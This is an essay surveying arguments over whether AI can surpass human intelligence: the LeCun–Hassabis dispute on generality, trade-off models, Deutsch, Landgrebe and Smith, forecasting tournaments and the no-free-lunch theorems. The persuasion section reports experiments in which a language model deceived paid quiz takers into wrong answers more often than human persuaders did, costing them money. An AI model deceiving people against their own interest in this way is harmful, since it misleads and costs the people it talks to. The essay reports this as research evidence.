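The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports Hassabis's reply. Hassabis begins by saying LeCun is "just plain incorrect", but he agrees that any practical, finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it is learning. His claim is about what the underlying design could learn. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis regards human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and calls them general in that sense.

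Hassabis also replied that Magnus Carlsen doesn't play chess perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move. But Hassabis finds it amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, reject Hassabis's charge that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say humans have neither. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine, and say that it would make little difference if it were, because finite resources would still confine people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

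The sliver shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already granted, but it does not show that they are narrow in the ordinary sense. Most of the problems outside the sliver have no pattern that anyone would want to find, and failing at them is little evidence of whether a mind can learn both medicine and plumbing. Hassabis's strongest evidence is the list of inventions, which shows that people can master tasks for which evolution never prepared them. His point about Turing machines is less persuasive as a description of people, because it assumes "enough time and memory", which people lack.

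That condition is easier to meet for machines, because engineers can add memory and processors to a computer and run it for longer. LeCun's own explanation of why people are bad at chess fits this view. He blames slow search and a small memory, which are both parts of the budget. On his account, a mind with faster search and a larger memory would play better, and he gives no reason to think it would have to be worse at anything else.

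Neither man was claiming that AI can't exceed human ability, and the fraction of possible problems a mind can solve doesn't determine whether it can. Two minds could both fail at nearly all possible problems even if one were a thousand times better than the other at everything people do.

### Many specialists in one machine

A machine might also avoid the trade-off between breadth and skill by combining many specialist systems and using whichever one suits the task. When the reader commenting on Hoel's essay suggested this, Hoel compared it to strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer. He thought a person could keep adding tools forever without getting one that does everything well, and that moving from hardware to software did not solve the problem.

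The reader replied that the trouble with strapping tools together is their weight and cost, but that a computer doesn't have to carry every tool. An AI that needs to play chess can write a chess program and run it, even though none of its circuits were made for chess. The reader compared this to a key-copying machine, which can make an enormous number of different keys without containing a separate part for each.

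This is a good answer to the sledgehammer argument, but to switch, the AI still needs time to write or load the program, space to store it, and enough understanding to know which program the job requires. Armstrong raised this last difficulty in his post. The ability to write good programs for any task might itself require the general intelligence it was supposed to replace.

*There are no free lunches* makes a similar case about styles of thinking. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person can't temporarily weaken their memory to be more creative. An artificial system might be able to, and the trade-off would then apply only at each moment, because the system could move to another point on the frontier later. Genewein and colleagues describe how a population of AIs could do this. Engineers could replay many lifetimes' worth of experience to train a specialist copy, run as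 many of these copies as the work required, and later stop them without losing anything.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives this view some theoretical support. Ebtekar and colleagues study an idealized learner that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Earlier work had shown that such a learner predicts as well as any specialist program, apart from a fixed penalty that can be very large when the specialist has useful background knowledge. They prove that if the learner has access to all the information that already exists, a specialist can do better only to the extent that its own code contains further information about the data.

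On this account, a specialist's advantage comes from what it knows, and a general learner can close the gap by acquiring the same knowledge. The result is seriously limited as a guide to real machines, because no computer can run the idealized learner and the proof ignores how much computation is needed. Much of a real specialist's advantage may come from needing less computation. A chess program, for example, wins partly because it spends all its computing time on chess.

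### Whether the skills can be combined

Switching works when each task needs one skill, but many jobs need several at once. Armstrong built a small model to show how a general mind might fail at such jobs. He gives each mind three scores from 0 to 100, for social, spatial and scientific intelligence. A mind's power is the product of the three scores, so a very low score in any of them is a serious weakness, which ought to favor generalists.

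He then supposes that three minds would be equally hard to build: (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500. The extreme specialist has the most power even though the formula penalizes imbalance, because in this imaginary world a high score in one area is easy to achieve when the others stay low. Armstrong suggests this could happen if, for instance, high social intelligence were not very hard to build but depended on a delicate balance that any improvement in spatial thinking would upset.

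Joining two specialists might not let an engineer escape the trade-off. Armstrong supposes that specialists of (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) interfere with each other when joined, so the combined mind manages only (21, 21, 5). Its power is 2,205, less than either specialist had alone, for about twice the effort. If nothing were lost, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000.

Armstrong offered these numbers only as something that "doesn't seem impossible", and he was still convinced that general intelligence can be built. He concluded that the most powerful and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general ability and one overwhelming strength. The model doesn't include a level of human ability, so it can't support a human-level ceiling. If human ability were (10, 10, 10), even the badly joined mind would be twice as good as people in two areas and half as good in the third.

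The model does show how much depends on how hard it is to combine skills. A commenter pointed out that computer scientists have an optimal method for combining the predictions of several experts. Armstrong answered that it works when all the experts are predicting the same thing. His example of a harder case was an expedition like Columbus's, where someone has to divide time among charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. Each decision affects the others, so combining the skills of a good flatterer and a good ship inspector isn't enough to lead the expedition well.

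People do solve this problem, however. *There are no free lunches* treats human civilization as a rough version of the superorganism that Hoel considered impossible. No person can survive what a tardigrade survives, but people can clear a square kilometer of tardigrades if they want to. They do this by combining the work of millions of specialists, even though language is vague and slow and many of the specialists duplicate each other's knowledge. The essay argues that a machine whose parts communicated directly could do much better. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't demonstrate it, and a fast connection between two programs helps little if neither can use what the other has worked out.

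Another reader of that essay agreed that human minds are not the best possible, but thought the difficulty of combining skills would affect how quickly AI overtakes people. If a capable mind has to be a large, intricate collection of partly specialized systems, engineers will have to improve it piece by piece, and bottlenecks in some parts will waste improvements in others. AI would then pass people gradually, in one area after another.

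The case for large gains above human ability therefore depends on two claims that its supporters have not yet established by argument alone. The first is that extra resources keep improving skills well past the level of the best people, as on the square-root curve, rather than reaching a maximum just above it. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will stop near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives", and expect diminishing returns or a shortage of compute to set the limit instead. The qualification about collectives matters because a thousand copies may outdo a person whom no single copy can beat. The second claim is that one system can use its skills together on the same job without losing most of them, as the joined mind in Armstrong's example does. A machine that could plan and lead the expedition would be evidence for this,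 but separate records at chess, translation and protein folding would not.

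## Views that place the limit somewhere other than trade-offs

AI could face a limit even without trade-offs. If people can already understand everything there is to understand, or if most tasks leave little room for improvement, then even a mind with vast resources and no conflict between its skills could not do much better than people. AI also could not exceed human intelligence if no computer can match it.

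### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares minds with computers. Early calculating machines could do only a few kinds of sum, but later computers became universal, as a Turing machine is. Deutsch thinks human thought made a similar jump to universality, and that there is no higher level.

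Deutsch argues that an AI could be faster than people and remember more, but could not reach a higher kind of understanding. Suppose some aliens had a theory that they could understand and we could not. Their thinking is a physical process, so a computer could in principle simulate it, and a person with a pencil could work through the same program. If the only obstacle is the number of steps, the person lacks time and memory, and tools can supply both.

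The argument is weakest where it relies on a pencil, because a person can carry out a calculation by hand without understanding what it means. Someone could work through a language model's arithmetic, produce a good answer in Chinese and still not know any Chinese. Deutsch can reply that people would learn the aliens' theory itself instead of copying out their brain activity. But this reply assumes two things that may be true but that nobody has proved: that every explanation divides into pieces small enough for a human mind, and that a person who has grasped the pieces can put them back together.

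Even if Deutsch is right that an AI could only be faster than people, speed alone could make a great difference. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a scientist could do a forty-year career's worth of thinking in about two weeks. If a language model does a trillion sums for every word it writes, a person doing one sum every ten seconds could in principle produce the same text, but would need more than 300,000 years for each word. Goldfeder and colleagues made much the same complaint about Hassabis's comparison of brains with Turing machines.

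Deutsch's argument is therefore about kinds of understanding and does not limit performance. An AI that surpassed people only in speed and memory could still outdo tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time, which is the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence. Deutsch points out that people could use the same computers as tools. But if they needed a machine for work that it could finish in a day and they could not follow in a lifetime, it would be odd to deny that the machine had exceeded them.

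### Whether mathematics can model intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a much lower ceiling. They argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, however fast computers become. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a living body in a natural and social environment. Such systems keep changing and never settle into a fixed range of states.
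2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Reproducing what a complex system does requires an adequate model of the whole system.
5. Therefore no computer program can reproduce human intelligence.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith take a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth across all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But a player who starts with $100 and has one win and one loss is left with $90, so nearly everyone who keeps playing eventually loses almost all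 their money.

A machine learning model that does well on its training data is sure to do well on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

They also answer two arguments that AGI must be possible. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, within a bounded range, as closely as anyone likes. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behavior is a fixed function at all. The second relies on a principle Deutsch proposed in 1985 (separate from his argument about explanation) that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They point out that applying it to a brain would require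 specifying the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles.

These are good replies, but they only show that the two arguments fail to prove AGI possible. To prove it impossible, Landgrebe and Smith need the fourth premise, and existing machines count against it. A chess program beats Magnus Carlsen without any model of Carlsen. Engineers also build language models without writing equations for a brain. They set a goal, such as predicting the next word, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model does it well.

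Landgrebe and Smith would say the trained network is still a mathematical model, and only a partial one. They accept that partial models of complex systems exist and give language models as an example. But a partial model can be better than a person at the part it covers. The atmosphere is a complex system, and weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Within that range, they are far better than anything a person could work out by looking at the sky. Enough partial models might cover most of what people do.

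The point about changing data has a similar gap, because a model without a guarantee of success may still succeed, and people have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But they are materialists, so they must accept that a physical system can do this. Evolution produced that system by trial and error, without modeling anything, and training might produce another. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the necessary data will never be available, above all for practical skills that people use without being aware of them.

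That claim is about data and can be tested. Landgrebe and Smith distrust the usual tests, with some reason. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a well-known programming test, SWE-bench Verified, after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of these flaws made the models' scores too low, though, because the tests rejected correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't show that AI lacks an ability.

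Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail when tested on material that is constantly renewed and absent from the training data. Questions about future events come close to that test, since nobody can train a model on an election that hasn't happened. As the results below show, the best AI systems now do about as well on such questions as the best human forecasters. These results, and the open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't cope with anything new. They have little bearing on unconscious practical skills, where Landgrebe and Smith's doubts are harder to dismiss.

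### Tasks that leave little room for improvement

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that however capable AI becomes, it would have little advantage over people in many areas, because people already do about as well as possible. They think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can "blow past human performance", as it did in chess. In many others they expect a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the phenomenon itself, and they think people are close to that limit. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this central passage in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Astral Codex Ten.

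Forecasting shows what this means. A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can remove the first term, and the second is the forecaster's own error. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a perfect forecaster, who says 70 percent, scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 percent scores 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the second term is already small for trained people.

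But the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can know. A poll that nobody else has read, or a better understanding of how a parliament works, can turn a 70 percent chance into a 90 percent one. An AI that finds more of the relevant information could therefore reduce error that looked irreducible to people.

Narayanan and Kapoor named two areas where their view is easy to test. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

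### AI against the best forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus runs the most direct test, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in early 2026 with 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past records, answered 99 of the questions, which ranged from gasoline prices to court rulings. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots could not see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combined their forecasts into a single team forecast. It combined the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

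On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are the ones given to the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest and earlier figures. The last column below converts each average into a typical case, in which the professionals gave the correct answer a 50 percent probability.

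| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In about a year, the bots went from clearly worse than the professionals to nearly equal. Luck could easily have produced the summer gap (p = 0.935), so it doesn't show that the professionals were better. But four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

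Other contests show similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up in November. By July, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In September a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at 15 percent.

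The ForecastBench result is the weakest of these. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for questions they never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with a snapshot of the superforecasters rather than a live opponent. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the problem too.) In addition, half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat that price. A system could therefore score well on those questions mostly by copying the price.

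The Metaculus tournaments avoid both problems, as well as the main fault of earlier claims that AI had caught up. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) explains that most of those claims came from testing models on questions whose answers were already known and could leak into training data or search results. The cup is less demanding because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and its questions cover only a few months.

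Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting holds so far. AI has matched a team of trained people but has not meaningfully outperformed such a team. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes their two predictions as already falsified or about to be, which was premature for the forecasting prediction.

But their explanation hasn't had a real test yet, because a system that matches people in 2026 is consistent with it whether it is right or wrong. If people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, AI should level off at about human level. If they aren't, AI would still have to reach human level before exceeding it.

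How far an AI could surpass human forecasters depends partly on how predictable the world is. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander discusses the best evidence for a nearby limit, a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent at predicting sports results and film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep games unpredictable, for instance by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets improved on blind guessing by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13, so world events are evidently more predictable than football.

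Alexander then makes what he admits are back-of-the-envelope estimates of the most an AI could achieve. Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 50 percent, and the event will happen. The AI's forecast would average 54 percent if it improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 56 percent if it improved on them by as much as the best human team beats ordinary superforecasters. With a lead comparable to that of chess programs over grandmasters, it would reach 62 percent. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

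On Metaculus's scale, those three cases would be leads of about 8, 11 and 22 points. The spring tournament had a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed, but a lead of 22 should be obvious within a season. A few more tournaments should therefore show whether it is possible to forecast much better than the best people, although they may not be able to rule out a small improvement.

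AI and human forecasters with equal accuracy can still differ in other respects. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week to answer one question, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But AI may still be weaker on some questions that matter more. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) that experts still expected top superforecasters to be better at conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a market crash.

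### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to check because most experiments measure opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned 900 people to debate online against either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some debaters received personal details about their opponent, such as age and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these details, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the cases where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without them, it had no clear advantage over people.

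This doesn't test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The participants lost nothing by changing their minds, and the human debaters had no special training.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Their experiment had 1,242 participants, some of whom took a quiz that paid them for correct answers. A persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. When the persuader pushed a wrong answer, the quiz takers went along with the model about 46 percent of the time and with the human persuaders about 35 percent of the time, and they earned less as a result.

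These people acted against their own interest, but only because they believed something false about a quiz question. Getting someone to hand over their savings or betray a friend is much harder. The result is some evidence against the prediction, since a model that is no longer new beat motivated people at deceiving others against their own interest. It doesn't refute the prediction, which was about trained people, because the human persuaders were again ordinary participants and not salespeople or negotiators.

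A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, suggested that persuasion might have a limit because people notice when someone is working against their goals, think about how it is being done, and adapt. This is plausible, and it would make any persuader's success temporary. But human persuaders have the same problem, and an AI that can track these changes more closely would still have an advantage.

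### Intractable plans and slow experiments

Some tasks are hard for every mind because of randomness, and others because they need more computation than any machine could do. Planning is a standard example of the second kind, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue against the idea of a fully general system.

In the simplest version of planning, a planner has a list of facts that are either true or false, and a set of actions that each change some of them. Thirty facts allow more than a billion situations. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a given goal is "PSPACE-complete", which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Almost all computer scientists believe that no method can solve every such problem quickly.

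A result like this describes how the hardest cases become harder as their size increases. Like the sorting limit, it applies to people as well as machines, and it doesn't determine how well either does on the cases they actually meet. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also believed to be intractable in the worst case. Yet in 2006 researchers used computers to find the shortest route through 85,900 points and prove it was the shortest, which no person could do by hand.

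Intractability can still shrink an AI's lead. If each extra step in a plan doubles the work, a machine a thousand times faster than a person can look only about ten steps further ahead, the same logarithmic pattern as in the earlier table. This limit matters most for problems without useful regularities, because a planner that can find a pattern doesn't have to search every possibility.

Kelly's objection concerns knowledge rather than computation. In his essay for The Technium, he uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading existing research, because the research doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to do experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything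 new about particles. Simulations help, but they are faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and someone has to check them against reality.

Kelly is right that this slows discovery, which is a good reason to doubt that a very capable AI would cure cancer within days. But it doesn't keep AI near human ability, because human scientists have to wait for the same cells. An AI could choose better experiments, run more of them at once and learn more from each result. Kelly himself expects AI to speed up science significantly. Mathematics and much of programming hardly need physical experiments.

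The delay does matter for some definitions of exceeding human ability. Suppose the problem is to show that a drug prevents a disease that takes five years to develop. Ten thousand experts could do it in ten years, but an AI given a tenth of that time could not, even if it designed the right drug on the first day.

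## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems limit a general learner

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to limit every kind of learning. Chollet wrote in a 2017 essay that because of them we know "for a fact" that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes this at length. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorems to argue against any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. Everyone in the dispute accepts the theorems, but they disagree about how much the theorems imply for the problems that people and machines actually meet.

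### A proof by counting

David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state it for yes-or-no problems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. If all such problems are weighted equally, every learner's average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen is exactly 50 percent.

A small example shows why. Suppose each input is a string of three bits, such as 010, and a hidden rule labels each string yes or no. There are eight inputs with two possible labels each, so 2⁸ = 256 rules are possible. A learner sees that the four inputs starting with 0 are labeled no, and that 100 and 101 are labeled yes. It has to predict the labels of the other two, 110 and 111.

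Four of the 256 rules fit the six known labels, one for each way of labelling the last two inputs. But most people would guess that the rule is "yes if the first bit is 1" and answer yes to both.

| True labels of 110 and 111 | Learner answers yes, yes | Learner answers no, no | Learner answers yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 right | 0 right | 1 right |
| yes, no | 1 right | 1 right | 2 right |
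| no, yes | 1 right | 1 right | 0 right |
| no, no | 0 right | 2 right | 1 right |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Any answer the learner gives for 110 is right under two of the four rules and wrong under the other two, and the same is true for 111. Averaged over the four rules, the sensible guess therefore does no better than its opposite.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that with n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. Of these, k^(n−m−1) give a given label to a given unseen input, so the chance of a correct prediction is 1/k.

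Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because using past problems to learn how to learn is itself a learning problem, and the theorems apply to it too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule and survives the day only if the rule gives the right answer to that day's input. After three days, every survivor has given three right answers. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day.

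### The version for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search, meaning the hunt for the best of many options, such as the cheapest delivery route. A problem is a function f that gives each option a cost. A search method a decides which option to examine next from the costs it has found so far. After it has examined m different options, it has a list of m costs, d. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

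Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where both sums run over every possible f, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a ends up with the list d on problem f. Averaged over all problems, every method is equally likely to produce any given list. A method that moves toward higher costs finds cheap options just as often as one that moves toward lower costs.

The theorem compares methods that have examined the same number of options, and Wolpert and Macready don't count running time. It therefore doesn't apply when a fast mind examines more options than a slow one in the same time. If one of a thousand boxes holds a prize and no pattern indicates which, a person who opens ten boxes has a 1 percent chance of finding it, while a machine that opens 500 in the same time has a 50 percent chance.

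A larger memory helps in the same way. In the three-bit example, a learner that remembers six labels gets seven of the eight inputs right on average, while one that remembers only two gets five. So even in a world with no patterns, a machine with more resources could beat people without contradicting the theorems.

### Equal weight on every problem

In such a world, nobody could learn anything from experience beyond what they had already observed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If all sequences of sky colors were equally likely, the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

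If the problems that people and lizards face were a fair sample of all possible problems, both species would predict no better than a coin toss. All minds with the same data and memory would be equally good, so there would be no distinct human level for a machine to reach. But humans do outperform lizards, as a reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out, so the problems the two species face can't be a fair sample. Anyone who uses the theorem, rather than Hoel's broader principle, to argue that AI must stay near human ability has to explain why the theorem didn't also limit humans to near lizard ability.

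Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that human intelligence is not general because people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. The fraction is certainly tiny. If each input has 60 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁶⁰ inputs, or about 10¹⁸, and 2^(2⁶⁰) possible rules for labelling them. A memory of 10¹⁵ bits, whether in a brain or a computer, has at most 2^(10¹⁵) states, so it can hold fewer than one in 2^(10¹⁸) of the rules.

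But a machine with a hundred times as much memory could also hold fewer than one in 2^(10¹⁸) of them, so the fraction doesn't distinguish a weak system from a much stronger one. Chollet made a similar comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), writing that human minds are unsuited to most conceivable tasks, much as human bodies are unfit for nearly all of the universe by volume. He still allowed for artificial systems more intelligent than humans.

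### Problems with patterns

Most of the rules in these counts have no pattern. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a piece of data, makes this idea exact. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than a list of the results. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages.

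Programs are strings of bits, and there are too few short programs to produce every longer string. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs that are at least k bits shorter. For k = 21, fewer than one string in a million can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. A rule for labelling inputs can also be written as a string, by listing its answers. Giving every rule equal weight therefore puts nearly all the weight on rules that a learner could only memorize.

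Lattimore and Hutter give simpler rules more weight instead. In the three-bit example, suppose that "yes if the first bit is 1" gets a weight of one half and the other three remaining rules get one sixth each. With these weights, the sensible guess of yes to both inputs is right 67 percent of the time on average, and answering no to both is right 33 percent of the time.

Their own weighting roughly halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. They prove that some learner beats chance under this weighting, but call the result extremely weak because the advantage could be very small. A learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with its data does much better on problems with a pattern, if it sees a good spread of examples. Suppose there are 16 four-bit inputs and the right label is the first bit. If the learner sees only the eight inputs that start with 0, the simplest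 rule is "always 0", and it mislabels the other eight. Choosing the training examples at random makes this failure very unlikely. Real programs can only approximate this learner, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data have the necessary patterns. If a model gives the correct label a probability of p, that label can be stored in about log₂(1/p) bits, so good predictions save space. The researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and on standard image collections, then added up the space needed to store the labels this way and to store the compressed network. On most of the tables and on the image collections, the total was much smaller than the space needed to store the labels without a model. This would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

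They also tried networks designed for images on data unrelated to images, such as records of clicks and airline delays. They turned each row of a table into a picture, with each pixel standing for one column. Image networks rely on neighboring pixels being related, which was not true of these pictures. The networks still predicted the labels well, and a preference for simple rules accounted for nearly all their success.

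Language models are also biased toward simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the length of its formula increased. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters produced simple bit sequences far more often than complex ones.

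These experiments are good evidence that very different real problems share enough structure for one kind of network to learn them. They don't show that a learner can be general without performing worse than specialized methods, because the image networks did well on tables but may not have matched the best methods for tables. People also tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, which makes published datasets easier to compress than a random sample of real problems would be.

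### The price of generality

Once there are patterns to find, a general learner can come very close to a specialist. MIRI's reply to Chollet shows this with a biased coin. A specialist that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession assumes nothing about which way the coin leans. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 200 tosses with 146 heads, the estimate is 72.8 percent, almost the same as the specialist's. The same rule could have adapted to a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time.

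A person is more general than Laplace's rule. If a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a person will soon predict every toss, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every possible program and favors short ones, is more general than a person. In a world of pure chance, none of these predictors has to do much worse than one that always answers 50 percent. Predictors can therefore be less or more general than people, although nobody can build Solomonoff induction and the example covers only the prediction of simple sequences.

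Ebtekar and colleagues use a formula for how far a generalist that combines specialists can fall behind the best one. Suppose a generalist contains a hundred prediction programs. It averages their predictions, weighting them equally at first and then giving more weight to those that have done well. The probability it gives to the whole series of events is then at least a hundredth of the probability that the best specialist gave. A common score for a prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower scores are better. On this score, the generalist falls behind the best specialist by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, in total, however long it runs. With a million specialists, the limit is about 20 bits.

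The generalist loses almost no accuracy, but it has to run a hundred or a million programs instead of one. A brain's fixed energy supply is too small for this, though a data center might have enough. The method also works only when all the programs are used to predict the same thing, as Armstrong pointed out.

A machine can often test its specialists once and then run only the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that it could choose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples. The chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source would, with more than 99 percent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

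### The measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter built the preference for simplicity into their definition of universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, and Υ(π) is its score. The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E, which contains all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with 20 bits about one millionth.

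With these weights, agents no longer all get the same score. Legg and Hutter's program that keeps a table of past actions and rewards scores higher than an agent that acts at random. But it fails in a very simple environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it ignores its previous action when choosing the next one. A version with a longer memory could learn to alternate and would score higher.

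Hoel's claim that Einstein would do badly on this measure overlooks the weights, because the score depends on how much each problem counts, not only on how many there are. Nobody can calculate Einstein's score, since there is no general way to compute K. The highest possible score belongs to an idealized agent called AIXI, and the formula gives no reason to think people are close to it.

### Limits that need no averaging

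How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a rule that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would expect it to map 0 to 0, but a cubic formula that also fits all three examples maps 0 to 9. That formula would count as the simpler rule in a language that had a short name for it. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore think Goldblum and colleagues left out a step. The past success of simple rules supports relying on them in the future only if we already trust past experience as a guide.

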